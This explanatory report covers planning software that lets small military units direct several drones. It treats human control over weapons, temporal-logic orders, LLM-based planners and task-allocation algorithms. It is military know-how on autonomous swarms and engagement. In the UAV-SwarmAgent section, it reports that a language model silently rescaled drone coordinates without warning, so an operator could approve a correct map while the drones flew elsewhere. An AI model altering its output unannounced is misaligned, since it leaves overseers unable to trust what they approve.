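# Coordinating soldiers and unmanned systems in combat: planning software and human control over weapons

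## The coordination problem a small unit faces

Planning software for unmanned systems turns a commander's order into timed tasks for a group of vehicles. An unmanned system is an air, ground or sea vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it by radio or it steers itself. The software matters most to a small unit, a squad or platoon of roughly 10 to 40 soldiers, which has few people to spare for operating vehicles. The war in Ukraine has made this shortage clear. Molloy estimates in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, that Ukraine used up more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, compared with about 10,000 a month in 2024. Most of those drones fly with their own crew, and Ukraine has fewer people to draw on than Russia.

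### Why a small drone takes a crew

A first-person-view drone, or FPV, is a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. The drone maker RSI Europe describes the other people the pilot needs. A navigator watches the same video on a screen, often next to video from a reconnaissance drone. The navigator also talks to headquarters and tells the pilot where to go. An engineer prepares the aircraft and its payload. If another drone relays the radio signal, somebody has to launch it, position it and change its batteries throughout the mission. A team that moves around also needs a driver.

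RSI Europe both trains and equips such teams, so it has a reason to make the work sound demanding, but other sources give similar numbers. *Crash and burn* (2025), in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, describes a commander and three or four operators. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted by The Straits Times in 2026, reports that even the smallest drone takes up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path.

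Flying more drones also takes more people. According to RSI Europe, six FPVs need six complete teams, plus someone higher up to coordinate them. Larger drones also need many people. In 2023 Major General Michael McCurry, who ran the US Army's aviation school, told Breaking Defense that a company flying Gray Eagle drones had 135 people or more, while a company flying crewed Apache helicopters had just over 30.

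### What changes when one person directs several

Drones can fly much of a mission without a skilled pilot. The Ukrainian bomber unit Lasar's Group flies to targets more than 25 minutes away. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) describes how the unit uses route-planning software to let one pilot handle up to five aircraft, connecting to each for only a few minutes. Similarly, a small reconnaissance drone flies itself to an observation point, stays there for 30 to 40 minutes and comes back, while the operator only turns the camera.

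Richard Drake, a guest author, argues in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026) that this changes the operator's job from flying to supervising. The operator sets an objective and some limits ("orbit and search this area"), and software handles the navigation and keeps the aircraft out of each other's way. Fewer people then have to sit near the front beside a transmitting antenna. Drake is making a case for buying such systems, and the savings reported so far are more modest than his title suggests. Serhii Kupriienko, founder of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, told Defense One (2025) that his product cuts a mission crew from nine people to three. A Ukrainian officer gave the same numbers for a three-drone mission in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*. So the crew falls from three people per drone to one. That frees six soldiers,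 which is a lot for a platoon, but one person is not yet running a fleet. Knowing how many people the same software needs for ten drones would settle the matter.

Software can take over piloting and much of the navigating, but people still have to fit the payload and drive the truck. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian unmanned-systems brigade, warned in the Euromaidan Press article that automated launch from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people.

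### A platoon, three aircraft and three tasks

Suppose a platoon of thirty has to cross open ground. This has become very dangerous because drones and other sensors make surprise difficult, and precise weapons can reach troops far behind the point of contact (Watling, 2025, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*). The platoon has three small unarmed aircraft, A, B and C. It wants one to watch a bridge, one to watch a road, and one to act as a radio relay, which means staying high enough to pass signals between soldiers and aircraft that cannot reach each other directly.

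Flying the three aircraft by hand takes five to seven soldiers, by RSI Europe's figures of two or three people for a reconnaissance drone and a dedicated pilot for a relay. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the platoon, not counting anyone assigned to monitor all three aircraft together.

Somebody has to coordinate the aircraft because their tasks depend on one another. If the bridge lies behind a ridge, A's pictures reach the platoon only through C. When C's battery runs low, the platoon loses its view of the bridge even though A still works. Someone must anticipate this, pick a replacement for C, and accept that the bridge or the road will go unwatched for a while. There are only six ways to pair three aircraft with three tasks, so a sergeant can consider them all in his head. With ten of each, there are more than 3.6 million. The difficulty for the platoon is having to redo this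 every few minutes while crossing a field.

### Agents, planners, swarms and loops

An agent is any member of the team that can take on a task. Aircraft A, a program that scans its video for vehicles, and the corporal carrying the spare batteries are all agents. The planner is software that turns goals and limits into timed tasks and assigns them to these agents.

A swarm is a set of vehicles that coordinate with one another and that a person commands as a group. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that having many systems is not the same as having a swarm. Three drones are not a swarm if each has its own pilot, or if one soldier directs all three but they never exchange data. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform"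 for what current technology does.

Unmanned vehicles form a swarm when they have collaborative autonomy, the ability to divide and adjust work among themselves without a human command for each step. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built its CODE programme around this ability. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) set the goal of one person commanding six or more aircraft, when each aircraft still needed several people.

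How much that person decides is a separate matter. Say the planner works out that B should leave the road and take over the relay. With a human in the loop, B stays where it is until the platoon leader approves. DARPA described this kind of arrangement for CODE, in which the aircraft would send recommendations and a supervisor would approve them, reject them or ask for more data. With a human on the loop, B sets off at once, and the leader watches and can call it back. With a human out of the loop, B sets off and nobody can stop it, perhaps because the radio link is down.

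These labels fit single decisions better than whole machines. One aircraft may choose its own route without supervision, swap tasks under supervision, and need a person's approval before doing anything that involves a weapon. In the Swarmer missions, the operator sets a target zone and gives the command to engage, and the drones then decide which of them releases its bomb and when. People disagree about whether this leaves a person in control of the weapon.

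### What Army researchers thought feasible in 2016

Hopes for robot squads predate the war in Ukraine. Young and Kott (2016) reviewed the field for the US Army Research Laboratory in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, limiting their scope to teams of 3 to 10 ground robots of the PackBot class. Many of their web references were accessed in March 2009, so the survey largely describes the field as it stood in the late 2000s.

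Young and Kott's test case is a platoon clearing a row of three-storey buildings. Normally the platoon leaves a squad in each cleared building, so it grows weaker as it advances. Young and Kott proposed leaving three to five small robots and five to ten fixed sensors instead. They thought the problem could be solved in the near term, but they listed many obstacles. The laser rangefinders that guided the best self-driving cars were too big for the robots, and at least one smaller alternative did not work reliably outdoors. Robots on different floors might lose radio contact. An intruder could also watch the patrol and learn to evade it, which most research on patrolling had not accounted for.

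In Army experiments covered by the survey, the robots needed a trained soldier, whom some called a Robotic NCO, to plan for them and control them. A platoon that replaces a squad with robots must therefore assign one of its experts to run them. Young and Kott expected robot squads to handle only a few suitable missions at first, and thought swarming a poor fit for so few machines with such well-defined jobs. By contrast, DARPA's *OFFSET* programme, now complete, envisioned small infantry units using upwards of 250 air and ground vehicles. Crews in Ukraine, with three or five drones to an operator or a small team, are still much closer to the survey's numbers.

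### One plan, or a plan the vehicles agree on

Planning can be central, with one computer holding the whole plan, or spread across the vehicles. Young and Kott imagine a central planner, a "chief robot" that receives the mission from a person, splits it into tasks, assigns them to the other robots, collects their reports and keeps revising the plan. This is a large advantage for a commander, who has only one plan to read and can approve it, change it or supply part of it himself.

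The drawback is dependence on the radio and on one machine. Orders and reports have to travel back and forth, and they often don't get through in a building or behind a ridge. The chief robot also carries a heavy computing load, so its answers lag behind events. The platoon leader's tablet might still show A at the bridge some time after A has turned for home.

In distributed planning the vehicles exchange messages until they settle on a division of the work. Young and Kott illustrate it with two patrolling robots that meet in a stairwell, which one of them now has to cover. Each computes what the extra task would cost it. The first arrives at 15.3 and the second at 12.7, so the second takes the stairs, and no central computer was involved. (The simplest variant drops even the bargaining, and each robot just reacts to what it senses by fixed rules.)

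A group like this can carry on when cut off from its commander. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (DARPA, 2018) describes aircraft in Arizona that shared information and allocated objectives among themselves. DARPA (2019) reported that in February 2019 a CODE group completed its mission with communications offline and no GPS. That is good evidence that the idea can work, but weaker evidence of how many aircraft can work together this way, because only six were real, up to 14 were simulated, and DARPA was reporting on its own programme.

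Distributed planning has its own problems. Vehicles can overload the network by exchanging too much data, as Ukrainian officers said early drones did, according to DroneXL (2025). Each vehicle also acts on what it senses locally, which may be wrong. The Straits Times article describes the Russian V2U attack drone, whose wing colour marks its place in a queue. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may jump the queue, and the drones behind it may follow.

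A commander's worst problem is probably that the group's behaviour is hard to predict. Young and Kott call market-based behaviour harder to understand and control than a central plan, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for linking each robot's rules to the behaviour of the whole group. When C's battery fails, A and B may quickly agree that B is easier to move. The platoon leader then learns that the road is unwatched, though watching it may have been his only concern.

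Most practical designs mix central and distributed planning. For instance, orders can go to a few "squad leader" vehicles, which pass them on to the rest. For three aircraft with a leader close by, a central plan seems the sensible default, with local rules for the minutes when a link is down. Distributed planning makes more sense as the group grows and radio links get worse.

### The planning cycle

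Whichever way the computing is arranged, the platoon goes through the same round of work:

1. State the order. The platoon leader gives the purpose and the limits: cover the crossing until the last squad reaches the trees, and keep the aircraft away from the village.
2. Divide the tasks. A takes the bridge, B the road, C the relay.
3. Time the plan and repair it. C must be in place before A flies behind the ridge, and when C's battery sinks early the plan has to change.
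4. Supervise. One soldier follows three aircraft while also crossing a field.
5. Decide on force. A's camera shows armed men at the bridge. A carries no weapon, but its picture may lead somebody else to fire.
6. Review. Afterwards the unit compares the plan with what happened and changes its settings, or the way it words its orders.

Young and Kott's chief robot would divide up the tasks, time them and repair the plan. People still give the order, decide on the use of force and carry out the review. In practice the steps overlap, and armed men at the bridge may force the platoon leader to go straight back to the first step.

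### Why soldiers are harder to plan for than vehicles

The planning software has to position soldiers as well as unmanned aircraft, and soldiers' movements are harder to calculate. Software can work out when an unmanned aircraft must turn back from its known speed and remaining battery charge, but nobody has comparable figures for a tired squad moving through mud.

Soldiers improvise, usually for good reason. A squad ordered to follow a ditch may find it full of water and take the hedge instead, while the planner keeps positioning the relay as if they were in the ditch. Soldiers also report late. Young and Kott note that the soldier controlling the robots most likely has to keep fighting as a member of the platoon and can give the robots only limited attention. Position trackers help by showing where a squad is, but they don't show what it is about to do.

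A soldier may also refuse a task he judges hopeless or unlawful, and a plan that counts on his obedience is then incomplete. Refusal is one of the few checks on a bad order, so it should not be treated as a fault in the soldier. Young and Kott observe that a commander can re-task robots far more often than soldiers would accept, and can knowingly sacrifice a robot. A planner that sends B back and forth every half minute wastes some battery, but a squad treated the same way would soon ignore the planner. The planner should therefore change soldiers' tasks rarely and make most of its revisions to the aircraft's tasks.

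Soldiers, however, understand orders more easily than robots do. Young and Kott give the example of a controller who wants his robots to "watch a shed in the back". A soldier would go round the back and look for a shed, but the robots have to match the word "shed" to something on a map that they may not have built yet.

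## Turning an order into tasks that machines can carry out

At the edge of the open ground, the platoon leader orders his three aircraft to "keep the bridge and road in view until the platoon is across, and stay off the school". A soldier could act on this at once, but an autopilot works with positions, heights and times, so a person or a program has to translate the order. Translation methods differ mainly in how much people work out before the mission and how much they leave to software during it.

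### Waypoints, plays and stored rules

The simplest way to turn an order into tasks is to give each aircraft a list of waypoints, points on the map that it visits in sequence. Aircraft A, for example, gets a point beside the bridge, a height and an instruction to circle. Almost any drone can follow such a list, and the platoon leader can check it on a map. But somebody has to work out every point for every aircraft, and the list doesn't record why A is there. When C's battery runs down, software that stores only waypoints has no way to determine whether the platoon still depends on C for its view of the bridge, or whether everyone has crossed and the view no longer matters.

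Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people work with automation, proposed directing machines by calling plays, as a sports team does. A play is a named pattern of action with adjustable settings. The platoon might have one called "cover crossing", with settings for the places to watch, the areas to avoid and the event that ends the task. The leader calls the play, fills in the bridge, the road and the school, and leaves everything else at its default. If he has more time, he can set the heights and routes himself. This choice of how much to delegate is central to their approach. Plays suit people under stress because a name is quick to say and everyone has practised what follows. They work badly when nobody has written a play for the situation. A leader in a hurry will probably call the closest one, and its defaults, such as a height that suited the training area, may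 be wrong for the task.

A hierarchical task network breaks a goal into smaller tasks by stored rules. Each rule has the form "to do this task, when these conditions hold, do these sub-tasks in this order". The planner keeps applying rules until every remaining task is something an aircraft can do directly, such as flying to a point or turning its camera. Suppose the library has two rules for watching a place. If the place is within radio reach, send an aircraft. If a hill blocks the signal, put a relay in position first and then send the aircraft. The bridge lies behind a ridge, so the order becomes:

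- Cover the crossing
  - Set up the relay: C climbs to a point above the ridge and stays there.
  - Watch the bridge: once C is in place, A flies behind the ridge, circles and points its camera at the bridge.
  - Watch the road: B flies to the road, circles and points its camera at it.
  - Finish: when the last squad reaches the trees, all three fly home.

Assigning the tasks to particular aircraft is a separate calculation. The software added a relay that the leader hadn't asked for because someone had written a rule that hills block radio. A person can also trace each task back to the rule that produced it, which helps when a plan looks odd. But experts have to foresee the situations and write the rules, and the planner can't handle situations they didn't cover.

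The school is missing from the list because staying away from it is a restriction on every other task, including the flight home, rather than a task that an aircraft can complete. Designers can attach the restriction to every rule, but they can easily miss one.

### Writing the order as a formula

Temporal logic handles restrictions like this well. It is ordinary true-or-false logic with a few words about time added. In linear temporal logic, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until", alongside the usual ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The platoon leader's order needs four statements, each of them true or false at any given moment:

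- *bridge*: a live picture of the bridge is reaching the platoon
- *road*: a live picture of the road is reaching the platoon
- *across*: the last squad has reached the trees
- *school*: an aircraft is inside a boundary drawn around the school

A first attempt at the order is then:

> ((bridge ∧ road) U across) ∧ □¬school

In words, both places stay in view until the platoon is across, and no aircraft is ever inside the school's boundary. Software can turn a formula like this into an automaton, a chart of states joined by arrows. The mission starts in a "crossing" state and moves to an "across" state when the last squad arrives. If the platoon loses its picture of the bridge during the crossing, or an aircraft enters the boundary at any time, the mission moves to a dead-end state. A planner can run a proposed plan through the chart before take-off and reject it if it reaches that state.

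Writing the order this exactly exposes problems with it. The formula is already false when the leader speaks, because the aircraft are still on the ground and neither place is in view. U also requires the platoon to get across eventually, which no aircraft can ensure. Logicians have a weaker "until", written W, that drops this requirement. Let *start* be true at the moment when the leader sends the platoon forward, and let → mean "if … then". A better version is:

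> □(start → ((bridge ∧ road) W across)) ∧ □¬school

One second without a picture still breaks the order. C has to land for a new battery eventually, and the leader would probably accept a short gap. He could instead require that a lost view always comes back, □(¬bridge → ◇bridge). But ◇ means "eventually" and sets no deadline, so a picture that returns an hour later would satisfy the formula. Linear temporal logic doesn't measure elapsed time. Other versions of temporal logic can express a limit such as "within 90 seconds", but someone has to choose that limit.

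In the formula above, the ban on the school never ends. If ¬school moves inside the inner brackets, next to the bridge and the road, the ban ends with the crossing, and an aircraft low on battery may then take a short cut home over the school. Both formulas are fair translations of what the leader said, though he almost certainly meant only one of them.

### What the platoon leader did not say

Each of the four statements also has to match something a sensor or a map can confirm. If the map shows two schools, or labels the building as a community centre, the software may protect the wrong place. "Off" could mean no landing, no flying overhead or no filming, and a drone can film a playground from well outside any boundary. "Across" could mean the first squad or the last, and either reading is doubtful if a wounded man is still lying in the field. The road may be three kilometres long, while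 a small camera covers a few hundred metres. A picture clear enough to show a truck may be too coarse to show whether the men beside it carry rifles.

It is also unclear which part of the order should give way if C fails and the platoon can no longer watch both the road and the bridge. The leader surely cares more about the ban on the school than about an unbroken view of the road, but he gave them equal weight in one sentence. A unit can settle some of this beforehand, for instance by agreeing that bans are absolute and that observation may be interrupted for a minute.

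A sergeant fills the remaining gaps in an order using training and knowledge of the leader. Engineers want to use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, for this task because it can also fill those gaps. This is risky because the model fills them with whatever its training makes likely.

### A language model tied to a formula

One way to reduce the risk is to let a language model propose the steps while a formula restricts their order. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, tested this in a study from May 2026. Their setting is an emergency at a chemical plant, with fires, leaks and injured people. The system works in four steps:

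1. Experts write the emergency rules as a temporal-logic formula. Software turns it into an automaton of the permitted task orders, such as rescuing people before fighting fires.
2. For each task, the language model looks up similar plans in a library and proposes several sequences of sub-tasks.
3. An optimiser picks a sequence and gives its sub-tasks to particular robots.
4. The operator corrects misidentified objects, confirms or edits the proposed plans, and can drag tasks from one robot to another.

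In one simulated gas fire, the preferred plan was to smother the flames with a metal mesh. A drone searched for mesh for two minutes and found none, so the system switched to a plan that used water, which the drone found within 35 seconds. Unlike a formula alone, the language model can suggest another way to do the job that still obeys the rules.

The main simulation had 40 robots, one operator and 41 tasks in 11 minutes. In a harder comparison with more tasks, the system completed 96% of them, while the best rival method completed 76%. Methods that used only a language model made most of their mistakes when choosing sub-tasks and assigning them to robots.

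Chen and colleagues also recruited 18 volunteers, three with relevant professional expertise and 15 without. After standard training, the volunteers worked through three scenarios of increasing difficulty, and the study compared planning by hand with planning through the system. Planning quality, a score for how closely a plan matches an expert answer, rose from 7.9 to 9.0. These are probably the non-experts' scores, since 9.0 is also reported as their score with the system. Experts using the system scored 9.8. They intervened an average of 1.1 times, compared with 0.3 for non-experts, and Chen and colleagues attribute the experts' better plans to this. The non-experts' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48, but Chen and colleagues give no matching figure for the experts. The comparison between the groups is weak because there were only three experts.

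The study's abstract reports a 49% drop in physiological stress, but according to the results section, that number comes from a questionnaire in which volunteers rated their own workload. The drop that the study derives from heart rate and skin measurements is about 11%.

The study reports 77% fewer interventions than with manual planning, but the operator in the main simulation still made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. In a trial with real robots, held in a model plant of 16 by 14 metres, three operators controlled eight robots with about 50 inputs in ten minutes. They completed every task, but relied on motion-capture cameras to locate the robots and on an unbroken radio network. A soldier crossing a field has neither, and can't touch a tablet every five seconds.

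Chen and colleagues report 100% accuracy in the ordering of tasks. That guarantee applies only to the formula, which can differ from what people meant. Their supplement prints both the written emergency plans and the experts' translation of them into formulas. For a high-voltage fire, the written plan recommends cutting the power or, alternatively, spraying foam. The formula requires cutting the power and then extinguishing the fire, so a crew that cannot reach the switch and uses foam breaks the rule. For a hydrogen sulphide leak, the written plan is to ignite the gas if feasible and then apply an absorbent such as activated carbon. Under the formula, either step is enough. The experts introduced these differences even though they were working in their own field and not in combat.

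### One sentence and a map

In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (October 2026), Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues gave a language model more freedom. The operator types a request such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A program at the ground station works out what to inspect and marks up to 15 points on an older aerial map. It shows the points to the operator, divides them among the drones and sends the drones off. A small model meant to run aboard each drone then checks the camera images for signs of fire.

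The system found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, which covered house fires, wildfires, vehicle collisions and oil spills. Three commercial language models did about equally well. In five of the 11 failures, the program had placed no point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the onboard model missed it.

A mission counted as a success if at least one of the reported images showed the incident. A typical mission returned 37 images, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57% of the images showed the fire, so somebody also has to look through the ones that don't. Computing took a median of 135 to 180 seconds per mission, depending on the language model, which is acceptable before a platoon sets out but far too slow when C's battery fails halfway across.

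Extra drones helped less than one might expect. Flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, and Sautenkov and colleagues fit it with a simple formula:

> T(N) = 332 + 174/N seconds

Here N is the number of drones. The 332 seconds are mostly the trip from the base to the search area and back, which every drone must make. Adding drones shortens only the remaining 174 seconds, and going from one drone to two achieves half of the largest possible saving. A platoon leader could use an estimate like this to decide how many drones to commit.

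In an early version of the system, language models wrote their own code for sending out the drones, and one rescaled the coordinates without any warning, which shifted every route. Sautenkov and colleagues then moved all the geometry into fixed code that the model can call but not rewrite. Models also invented points. The system now discards an answer when several supposed buildings lie on one line at equal spacing, since real houses rarely do, but a false point in a plausible position would still pass this filter.

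All of this happened in simulation, with artificial incidents, fixed requests and no human participants. Sautenkov and colleagues measured whether the drones found something, but not whether they stayed out of a forbidden area, so the results provide little evidence about the second half of the platoon leader's order.

### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of real vehicles from different makers. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) asks for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for any make of vehicle. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, runs the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group,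 the successor to Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small drones quickly. Defense One describes the challenge as a sign that the Pentagon is now considering how to command what it buys, beyond buying in bulk.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is a play with two settings, which older software could handle. Another order tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses Line Bravo. To carry it out, the software needs a condition, a definition of "threat", and some idea of what to do if one crosses, but the order leaves out that last part. The software must also cope with broken radio links and show the operator accurately which vehicles he can still reach, which the guidance calls "preventing false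 assumptions of control".

Companies could enter only before the first round, or "sprint", and any company that fails a sprint is eliminated. Those that do well move straight to further contracts. The first sprint was to begin within ten days of selection, with harder ones following over about six months. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes five phases, starting with software alone and moving to live vehicles. The later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the challenge extends well beyond translation to the use of weapons.

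What the public knows about the AI companies' part comes mostly from Bloomberg, and much of it rests on unnamed sources:

- **OpenAI** is a partner in two of the selected bids. Unnamed people said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) that its technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, with no part in flying the swarm or choosing targets. This claim has better support than most, because Bloomberg later reviewed one of the submissions and found a translation role in it.
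- **SpaceX and xAI** are competing together, according to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).
- **Anthropic** applied and lost, according to the unnamed people in the NDTV report. They said it had offered its Claude model for translating a commander's intent and coordinating the drones, but not for targeting or weapons decisions. Bloomberg could not establish why the bid failed, and Anthropic declined to comment.
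- **Google** won a place and withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) relies on unnamed people for this, and on records that refer to an internal ethics review.

These reports contradict Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), which in February called xAI the only leading AI lab bidding in the contest, apart from OpenAI, which had a limited role.

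Several unnamed defence officials wanted generative AI to translate commands but not control the drones, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. This limit is sensible, but translation errors can still be serious. If the AI drops "stay off the school" from an order, the aircraft can fly over the school even if every later program works perfectly.

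In November 2026 the challenge was still running, well past its original six months. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators were running live tests of whether the entries reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends, and until then outsiders cannot tell how often any entry misinterprets an order.

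Outside the challenge, the Australian start-up Breaker Industries is also developing voice control of drones, for the Boxer armoured vehicle. Defense News' *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a soldier with less than 30 minutes of training directed several drones through the vehicle's ordinary headset while doing his normal job. This suggests that voice control is easy to learn, but the article gives no error rate, and the next trials are not due until mid-2027.

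### Catching a misread order

Soldiers already read orders back over the radio. If planning software only repeats the leader's words, it confirms only that it received them. A useful read-back comes from the finished plan and includes the details that the software filled in: "Bridge and north road in view from your go until the last squad reports from the trees. Up to 90 seconds without the road when the relay changes. Nothing within 200 metres of the primary school, including on the way home." The leader can then object to the north road or the 90 seconds. If the software drops a limit, the leader is less likely to notice, because the read-back doesn't mention it. Always including a line for forbidden areas would help, because a leader who has just named one should notice the mistake on hearing "forbidden areas: none".

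Displaying the plan on a map is better for catching invented or misplaced points, but the display has to use the same data that go to the aircraft. In the early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, the model rescaled the coordinates just before dispatch, so an operator could have approved a correct map while the drones flew somewhere else. A map also shows little about conditions, such as what B will do if C fails.

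There is some evidence that human checks are worth the delay. When Chen and colleagues removed them, planning time fell from 15.2 seconds to 2.5, but planning quality also fell, from 9.8 to 5.9. Their operators used tablets and had no other tasks. It is unknown whether a tired platoon leader would catch as many errors, and Sautenkov and colleagues list a similar question first for their own user study.

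Formal checking means testing the plan against the formula before take-off. It can find a route that crosses the school's boundary, or a relay swap that leaves the road unwatched, without relying on someone to spot it on a screen. It can also show that an order is impossible. If the crossing will take longer than C's battery lasts and there is no spare aircraft, no plan can keep both places in view throughout, and the leader should know this before his soldiers step into the open. The software should then show him which demands conflict and let him choose between them, because a planner that drops one without telling him may drop the requirement to avoid the school. Formal checking cannot find a mistake in the formula or a school that is missing from the map.

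For a small unit, the safest arrangement is probably to limit the language model to picking a play and filling in the settings. Fixed code handles the geometry and the formal check, and anything that fits no play goes back to the leader as a question. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. Bans that hold on every mission, such as those on schools and hospitals, can go on the map beforehand so that they don't depend on a spoken sentence.

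## Dividing the tasks among vehicles and soldiers

The platoon leader's order has become three tasks: watch the bridge, watch the road and relay the radio signal. So far A has been assigned the bridge, B the road and C the relay, but nobody has checked whether a different division would be better. Task allocation means deciding which agent does which task. Its simplest form is the assignment problem, in which each pairing of an agent with a task has a score, each agent takes at most one task, and the goal is to maximize the total score.

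### Scores and limits

Suppose A has the best camera and the biggest battery. B's camera is nearly as good, but its battery is small. C has a poor camera and a strong radio. The planner scores each pairing from 0 to 10:

| | Bridge | Road | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |

B scores only 1 on the road because the road is three kilometres long and B would have to keep coming back for a new battery.

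A quick way to divide the tasks is to take the highest-scoring pair first, then the highest that remains. The highest number in the table is 8, so A gets the bridge. C on the relay is next with 6, which leaves B with the road for 1 point and a total of 15. This is the plan the platoon already had. But if A watches the road, B the bridge and C stays on the relay, the total is 7 + 7 + 6 = 20. Compared with this division, the platoon's plan gains one point on the bridge but loses six on the road. The other four divisions score 13, 13, 12 and 7.

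In symbols, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score of agent *i* on task *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if agent *i* gets task *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The planner then has to

> maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, where Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every agent and Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task

Some limits are easy to add. If the road needs a thermal camera and B has none, or if C's battery can't get it to the bridge and back, the planner rules out that pairing of vehicle and task before it starts assigning tasks.

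Limits that tie one task to another are harder to handle because a table of separate scores can't represent them. The bridge lies behind a ridge, for example, so the 7 or 8 points for watching it are worth nothing unless an aircraft is relaying the picture. *Complex Task Allocation in Mixed-Initiative Delegation* describes tasks as a tree, with conditions on their order, place, time and use of resources. Its search algorithm, meant for teams of unmanned aircraft in emergencies, is sound and complete, meaning that any allocation it returns meets all the conditions and that it finds one whenever one exists. These properties don't guarantee that the allocation is close to the best one.

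### Finding the best assignment exactly

The Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, can handle tables too big to work through by hand. It uses losses instead of scores.

1. Subtract every score from the highest one, 8. A's row becomes 0, 1, 4, B's becomes 1, 7, 5 and C's becomes 6, 6, 2.
2. In each row, subtract the smallest number from all the others and from itself. A's row stays the same. B's becomes 0, 6, 4 and C's becomes 4, 4, 0.
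3. Do the same in each column. Only the road column changes, because its smallest number is 1. The rows are now 0, 0, 4 for A, 0, 5, 4 for B and 4, 3, 0 for C.
4. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and each column. B has a zero only at the bridge and C only at the relay, so A takes its zero at the road.

Every complete assignment uses one number from each row and one from each column. Subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column therefore lowers every assignment's total equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Since no number is below zero, no assignment can be better than one made up entirely of zeros.

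Often there aren't enough zeros after step 3. In that case, the method covers all the zeros with as few straight lines as possible and finds the smallest uncovered number. It subtracts that number from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry where two lines cross, and goes back to step 4.

The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the team's size. Ten aircraft and ten tasks take something like a thousand steps, multiplied by a small constant, which any tablet can do in an instant. But the method needs all the scores in one place, so every aircraft must be able to communicate with the tablet.

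When vehicles and soldiers can stay in contact, few methods divide tasks better than a central planner. *Multi-agent coordination techniques for naval tactical combat resources management* (Benaskeur, Bossé and Blodgett, 2008) compared a central coordinator, a shared whiteboard and a mediator for coordinating the defences of a Canadian warship, where the agents are both people and programs. It concluded that the central coordinator should be the most effective. That finding may not apply to a platoon, because a ship's systems are metres apart, while a platoon's aircraft may be out of contact behind a hill.

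### Letting the vehicles bid

In an auction, each aircraft calculates its own score for each task. Every task starts at a price of zero. An aircraft bids for the task with the highest score after subtracting the price, raising that price until the task is worse for it than its second choice by a small fixed step, here 0.1.

1. A prefers the bridge (8) to the road (7), so it raises the bridge's price by 1.1.
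2. For B the bridge is now worth 7 − 1.1 = 5.9, and its second choice, the relay, is worth 3. B raises the price by another 3.0, to 4.1, and takes the bridge from A.
3. C prefers the relay (6) to the road (2) and takes the relay at 4.1.
4. A has no task. The bridge is now worth only 3.9 to A, while the road is still free and worth 7. A takes the road.

Every aircraft has a task, and the total score is 20. A switched to the road because of the bridge's price, and no program had to compare whole plans. In general, this kind of auction falls short of the best total by at most the price step multiplied by the number of agents. With three agents and whole-number scores, the auction therefore finds the best total exactly if the step is smaller than a third.

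Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out the messages that networked computers could use to assign tasks to one another through bidding. His example was a simulated network of sensors and processors that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. A computer that has a task to assign becomes the manager of that task and broadcasts a short description of it, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle computers that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on one. The manager awards the contract to a bidder, which becomes the contractor and reports back when it has results. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

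For the platoon, an announcement might open the relay task to any aircraft with a relay radio and at least 40 minutes of battery. Each reply would include the aircraft's position and charge, and no replies would be accepted after five seconds.

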